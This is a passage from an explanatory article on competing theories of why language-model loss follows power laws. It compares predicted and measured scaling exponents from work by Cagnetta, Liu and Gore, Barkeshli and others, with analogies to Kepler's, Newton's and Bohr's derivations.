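Cagnetta and colleagues tested the theory on TinyStories (short stories written by OpenAI's models) and WikiText (Wikipedia articles). For TinyStories they measured γ = 0.325 and β = 0.88, which gives an exponent of 0.325/(2 × 0.88), or 0.185. Doubling the usable context takes about 3.4 times as much data and narrows the gap by 20 per cent. Halving the gap takes a context 8.4 times as long and about 43 times as much data. For WikiText the exponent is 0.265/(2 × 0.94), or 0.141, and halving the gap takes nearly 140 times as much data.

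### How well the predictions fit

The table compares these predictions with exponents fitted to the losses of trained networks. The measured ranges are 95 per cent confidence intervals, and the other uncertainties are standard errors.

| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| γ | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.265 ± 0.016 |
| β | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.94 ± 0.16 |
| Predicted exponent | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |
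| Measured, first 5 points | 0.177 to 0.195 | 0.132 to 0.155 |
| Measured, all points fitted | 0.149 to 0.175 (12 points) | 0.147 to 0.161 (8 points) |

The predicted exponent agrees well with the measured one for TinyStories, although the measured exponent gradually decreases as the fit includes larger datasets. Cagnetta and colleagues expect the prediction to fail once the usable context approaches the longest context the network can process.

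The WikiText test is looser, because two standard errors either side of the prediction give a range from 0.09 to 0.19, which also includes the exponent for TinyStories. The two predictions differ by 0.044, with a combined standard error of about 0.028. The measured exponents differ in the predicted direction, but two datasets with errors this large are not enough to show that the theory explains the difference.

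Of the two inputs, only β can be measured without training a network, by counting pairs of tokens. Counting doesn't work for γ, because the number of possible contexts grows exponentially with their length, so Cagnetta and colleagues estimated it from the losses of trained networks. This isn't circular, because γ describes how the loss changes with context length in a network trained on plenty of data, while the predicted exponent describes how it changes with the amount of data. Several network designs also gave compatible values of γ. But the WikiText value rests on only the three shortest contexts, because the losses for longer ones had not clearly settled.

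A stricter test uses the loss at each context length n separately. Longer contexts need more data before they help, so the curves of loss against data differ greatly between context lengths. The theory implies that the curves will coincide if one divides the amount of data by n^(2β) and multiplies the loss by n^γ. After this rescaling, the curves roughly coincided for both datasets, and the match got visibly worse when the researchers moved β outside its error range.

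The one exception was networks modelled on Meta's LLaMA and trained on TinyStories. Their curves matched best with β at about 0.65, which would give an exponent of 0.25 in the formula, yet their overall loss still agreed with 0.185. Cagnetta and colleagues do not explain this discrepancy.

### The assumption of fast learning

More data can also help a network make better use of the context it already has. The derivation assumes that this improvement is fast. If the loss from poor use of a given context shrinks as D^(−δ), the overall exponent is the smaller of δ and γ/(2β). The text alone determines the exponent only if δ is larger.

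Cagnetta and colleagues checked this for contexts of up to 12 tokens in TinyStories, using only datasets at least ten times larger than each context required. Every estimate of δ exceeded 0.185. The comparison somewhat favours their assumption, because they subtracted a lower limit from each loss before fitting δ but not before fitting γ, and this subtraction makes an exponent larger.

They expect the assumption to fail for shallow networks and for models that count short word sequences. Some designs might also do better than the theory allows. On artificial languages built from nested rules, one type of network needed less data than step 2 suggests, because its design let it apply what it learned at one position to others.

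The tests were small by current standards. Most of the networks had between 98 million and 600 million parameters, and the usable context reached only a few tens of tokens, enough to cover grammar and a few sentences. Commercial developers train on trillions of tokens with contexts of 100,000 or more, and nobody knows whether the usable context is still the main constraint at that scale.

### Other ways to get the exponent from the data

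Several older theories also derive the power law from a property of the data. Utkarsh Sharma and Jared Kaplan use the number of independent ways in which the data vary, d. The data lie near a d-dimensional surface, or manifold, inside the much larger space of possible inputs. A network with N parameters can divide this surface into about N patches, each with a width proportional to N^(−1/d). If the network fits a linear function to each patch, its error is proportional to the square of the width, and its squared error to the fourth power. The loss then falls as N^(−4/d).

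Kaplan's exponent of 0.076 for model size would make d about 53, while Besiroglu's 0.348 would make it between 11 and 12. Testing the theory therefore requires a separate measurement of d and agreement on which exponent to compare it with. *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, by Maissam Barkeshli and colleagues, raises the more basic objection that text has no obvious manifold, because it consists of separate tokens.

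A second theory treats knowledge as a long list of separate skills, some needed much more often than others. Suppose the frequency of the kth most common skill is proportional to k^(−(1+a)). A network with room for K skills learns the K most common ones, and the loss from the rest is proportional to K^(−a). If K grows in proportion to the number of parameters, the exponent for model size is a.

The same theory gives an exponent for data. If a network needs a certain number of examples of a skill to learn it, learning K skills takes an amount of data proportional to K^(1+a), where a is the exponent for model size. The data exponent is then a/(1 + a), which is smaller than a. With Besiroglu's 0.348 for model size, it should be 0.26, but his fit gives 0.37. At least this simple version of the theory therefore conflicts with the best-known measurements.

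A third theory uses the covariance spectrum of the data, which lists how much the data vary along independent directions, starting with the largest. If the variation along the kth direction falls as k^(−s), a model that captures the first m directions leaves an error proportional to m^(−(s−1)). Researchers have worked out the mathematics for models that combine a fixed set of features, but real networks learn new features during training. Simon and colleagues note that theories of fixed features often overestimate how much data a network needs.

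### Superposition

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, start from the limited width of a language model. The model represents each token or concept as a direction in a space with m dimensions, where m is the model's width. It may have to represent more than 50,000 tokens in at most a few thousand dimensions, so the directions have to overlap, which is known as superposition.

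"Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling" studies a small model that compresses a list of features into m numbers and then tries to recover the list. The paper varies how much the features overlap in those m numbers. When the model stored only the most common features, the loss followed a power law only if the feature frequencies did. When it stored all of them with overlaps, the loss was roughly proportional to 1/m, even if the frequencies fell exponentially or linearly with rank.

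The squared components of a unit vector along m perpendicular axes add up to 1, so their average is 1/m. Directions spread evenly through the space therefore interfere with one another by about 1/m on average. Doubling the width m halves this interference, whatever the features represent.

If the frequency of the kth most common feature falls as k^(−α), the exponent for width is approximately the larger of 1 and 2(α − 1), so it stays near 1 until α exceeds 1.5, then rises. The researchers found this rule by experiment and could explain only its two extremes. For tokens in real text, α is close to 1, so the exponent for width should be 1.

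Liu and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04 for width in four families of language models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. For Hoffmann's models, they inferred 0.88 ± 0.06 by combining the exponent for model size with the rate at which the number of parameters grew with width. Both figures are close to 1 but about two standard errors below it. Some of the difference may come from the small model's omission of depth, which also increases in larger models.

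### Power laws from data without power laws

Barkeshli and colleagues tested whether training data must contain a power law for a model's loss to follow one. They built a random network of 8,192 points joined by about 53,000 links and generated sequences by stepping from each point to a randomly chosen neighbour. Neither the links nor the sequences contain a power law, but the loss of a two-layer transformer trained to predict the next point still followed one closely. They then trained transformers on sequences that increasingly resembled English. The table gives the average exponents.

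| Training data | Exponent for model size | Exponent for data |
|---|---|---|
| Random steps between points | 1.03 | 0.75 |
| Sequences based on pairs of tokens in English | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Text generated by a one-layer transformer | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Text generated by a two-layer transformer | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| English web text | 0.35 to 0.5 | about 0.5 |

The exponent for model size falls by half or more as the data become more like English, but the exponent for the amount of data hardly changes after the second row. A theory in which the data determine the exponents would have to explain this difference.

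For English, the exponent for model size was 0.35 with the standard training method and about 0.5 with a method that adjusts the initial parameters and learning rates to the network's width. The experiments also differed in context length and in the number of sequences per training step, and Barkeshli and colleagues call the evidence preliminary. If it holds up, the exponent doesn't depend on the training text alone.

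The experiment with random steps doesn't refute the theory of Cagnetta and colleagues. Only the current point in those sequences helps to predict the next one, so a longer context is useless and all the improvement comes from making better use of one token. Under the theory, δ would then set the exponent. But the experiment shows that a power law in the loss is not evidence that the context is the constraint.

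### The case for universal exponents

Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, go further and argue that the exponents of current language models are fixed. Data and design would then affect mainly the coefficients, the numbers that multiply each power. They present this as a hypothesis that needs more verification. The exponents are:

| Quantity | Exponent | Proposed reason |
|---|---|---|
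| Training time | 1/3 | Learning slows as predictions become confident |
| Width | 1 | Overlapping directions interfere less |
| Depth | 1 | Errors average out over similar layers |
| Amount of data | 1/3 | Each training step uses new text |
| Number of parameters | 1/3 | Follows from width and depth |
| Computation | 1/6 | Follows from data and parameters |

The first exponent, 1/3, comes from the softmax function, which turns a network's raw scores into probabilities. As the network's predictions become more confident, the same change in its scores changes the loss less, so training slows down. The loss falls at a rate proportional to its own fourth power, which makes it proportional to the inverse cube root of time, measured as the sum of the learning rates over all steps.

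Liu and Gore use an exponent of 1 for depth, assuming that the layers do similar jobs and make independent errors, which average out like repeated measurements. They note that the exponent would be 3 if the layers instead carried out one smooth transformation in small steps, but they choose 1 because real language models seem to fit the first assumption. Simon and colleagues describe a related choice between two mathematical limits for very deep networks and say it isn't clear which matters more.

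The exponents for parameters and computation follow from those for width and depth. The number of parameters, N, is roughly 12 times the width squared times the depth. If width and depth grow in proportion, each scales as N^(1/3), so a loss inversely proportional to either falls as N^(−1/3). If parameters and data also grow in proportion, each scales as the square root of the computation, C, so the loss falls as C^(−1/6).

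Liu and Gore's formula for networks of the best shape fits Hoffmann's data and a separately designed model family called Farseer well, with three free constants instead of the five in Hoffmann's formula. For Pythia, a family of openly published models, they also fitted the exponent for training time and found values between 0.31 and 0.37 in the four sizes they tested. The evidence for width and depth is weaker, because in Pythia they fitted three constants to six models, and in Farseer the width is always proportional to the depth, so the two effects can't be separated.

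Barkeshli and colleagues' analysis of Hoffmann's data offers some independent support. They found an exponent of 0.16 for computation, close to 1/6, without assuming a formula for how size and data combine. But when they fitted each network size separately, the exponent for data mostly ranged from 0.3 to 0.6, which is hard to reconcile with a fixed 1/3 unless much of the variation is fitting error. Their two-layer transformers also gave about 0.5 for English, although Liu and Gore claim fixed exponents only for large, well-trained models.

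### Whether the data or the network sets the exponent

The two theories differ on whether the exponent depends on the text. Cagnetta and colleagues attribute the different exponents of TinyStories and WikiText to differences in the datasets' statistics. Liu and Gore's theory implies that a large model would have an exponent of 1/3 on both, with different coefficients. The difference matters in practice because halving the reducible loss takes 8 times as much data with an exponent of 1/3 and about 42 times as much with an exponent of 0.185.

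Liu and Gore suggest that both theories may be right at different stages of training. Early on, the network's predictions are uncertain and its progress depends on the data. Later, the predictions become confident and the loss falls with an exponent of 1/3. This would require the limit set by the data to disappear. Otherwise, if the loss were the sum of two parts, one falling with an exponent of 0.185 and the other with 1/3, the slower 0.185 part would eventually dominate.

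Part of the disagreement may come from the fitting. Cagnetta and colleagues fitted the total loss, without subtracting an irreducible part. Barkeshli and colleagues found that this omission nearly halved the exponent for model size in Pythia. Subtracting an irreducible loss would also raise γ, and with it the predicted exponent. So the theory's prediction for the reducible loss may not be 0.14 to 0.19.

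Training the same large network on texts with clearly different values of γ/(2β) would be a better test than comparing published exponents. If the exponent changed with the text as predicted, it could not be universal.

### Comparison with Newton's and Bohr's derivations

The predicted exponent of 0.185 for TinyStories is the nearest equivalent so far to Bohr's calculation of the Rydberg constant, which came within about 6 per cent of the measured value. The prediction has no free constant and differs from the middle of the measured ranges by between 1 and 14 per cent, depending on how many datasets the fit includes. But the theory doesn't give the coefficient or the irreducible loss, so nobody can calculate the loss from it.

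The derivation by Cagnetta and colleagues also starts from two power laws that they observed in text but did not derive. Kepler similarly tried to explain his third law with a rule for the planets' densities, but he could not measure those densities, whereas researchers can measure β and γ, the exponents of the two power laws. Cagnetta and colleagues suggest that both laws come from the nested structure of language, in which words form phrases and phrases form sentences.

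Differences in the exponent between collections of text would support the theory if the statistics of text explained them, in the way that the mass of the central body explains the constant in Kepler's third law. The analogy is imperfect, because Kepler's exponent never changes. Liu and Gore's proposal is closer to Kepler's law in that it fixes the exponents and lets the coefficients vary. However, they can't yet calculate those coefficients from other measurements, whereas Newton could calculate the constant for bodies orbiting the Earth this way.

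The theories also imply some deviations. In WikiText, the correlations between tokens follow one power law up to a distance of about 32 tokens and another beyond that. If Cagnetta and colleagues are right, the exponent for data should change when the usable context passes that distance. Their experiments stayed within the first range. By step 2, extending the usable context from 32 to 64 tokens would take about 3.7 times as much data, so the test seems feasible. If the change appears, the theory will have used correlations in the text to predict it before any network reached it, much as Bohr's theory predicted the shift of deuterium's lines before anyone had seen them.

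Liu and Gore's theory implies that design changes such as mixture-of-experts, in which only part of the network processes each token, should change the coefficients but not the exponents. A large model that used softmax and had a clearly different exponent would be evidence against the theory.

A power law may need no special explanation. Networks may produce power laws as readily as random stable planetary systems produce roughly geometric spacing. Power laws appear when the data consist of random steps between points, and when features overlap, whatever the frequencies of those features. Barkeshli and colleagues judged their fits partly by comparing them with exponential curves, which is a weak test for a loss that falls ever more slowly. If so many systems give a power law, the shape of the curve can't show which theory is right. The value of the exponent and how it changes with the text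 or the network are much better evidence.

Simon and colleagues reviewed the state of theory in April 2026 and wrote of the exponents' origin, "We still do not know." They cite the work of Cagnetta and colleagues as recent progress, and regard predicting exponents quantitatively from first principles as the decisive test. They also observe that the exponents don't look like simple fractions, which conflicts with Liu and Gore's later proposal. The conflict depends on how one fits the exponents, however, since values such as 0.35 and 0.37 are not far from 1/3.

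Simon and colleagues expect a theory of learning to explain what determines the exponents within the next decade. Some sceptics say the field needs a theory of data instead, but Simon and colleagues think it needs both. Experiments by Barkeshli and colleagues support that view, because the exponent for model size changed when they simplified the text, and apparently also when they kept the text the same and changed how they trained the network.
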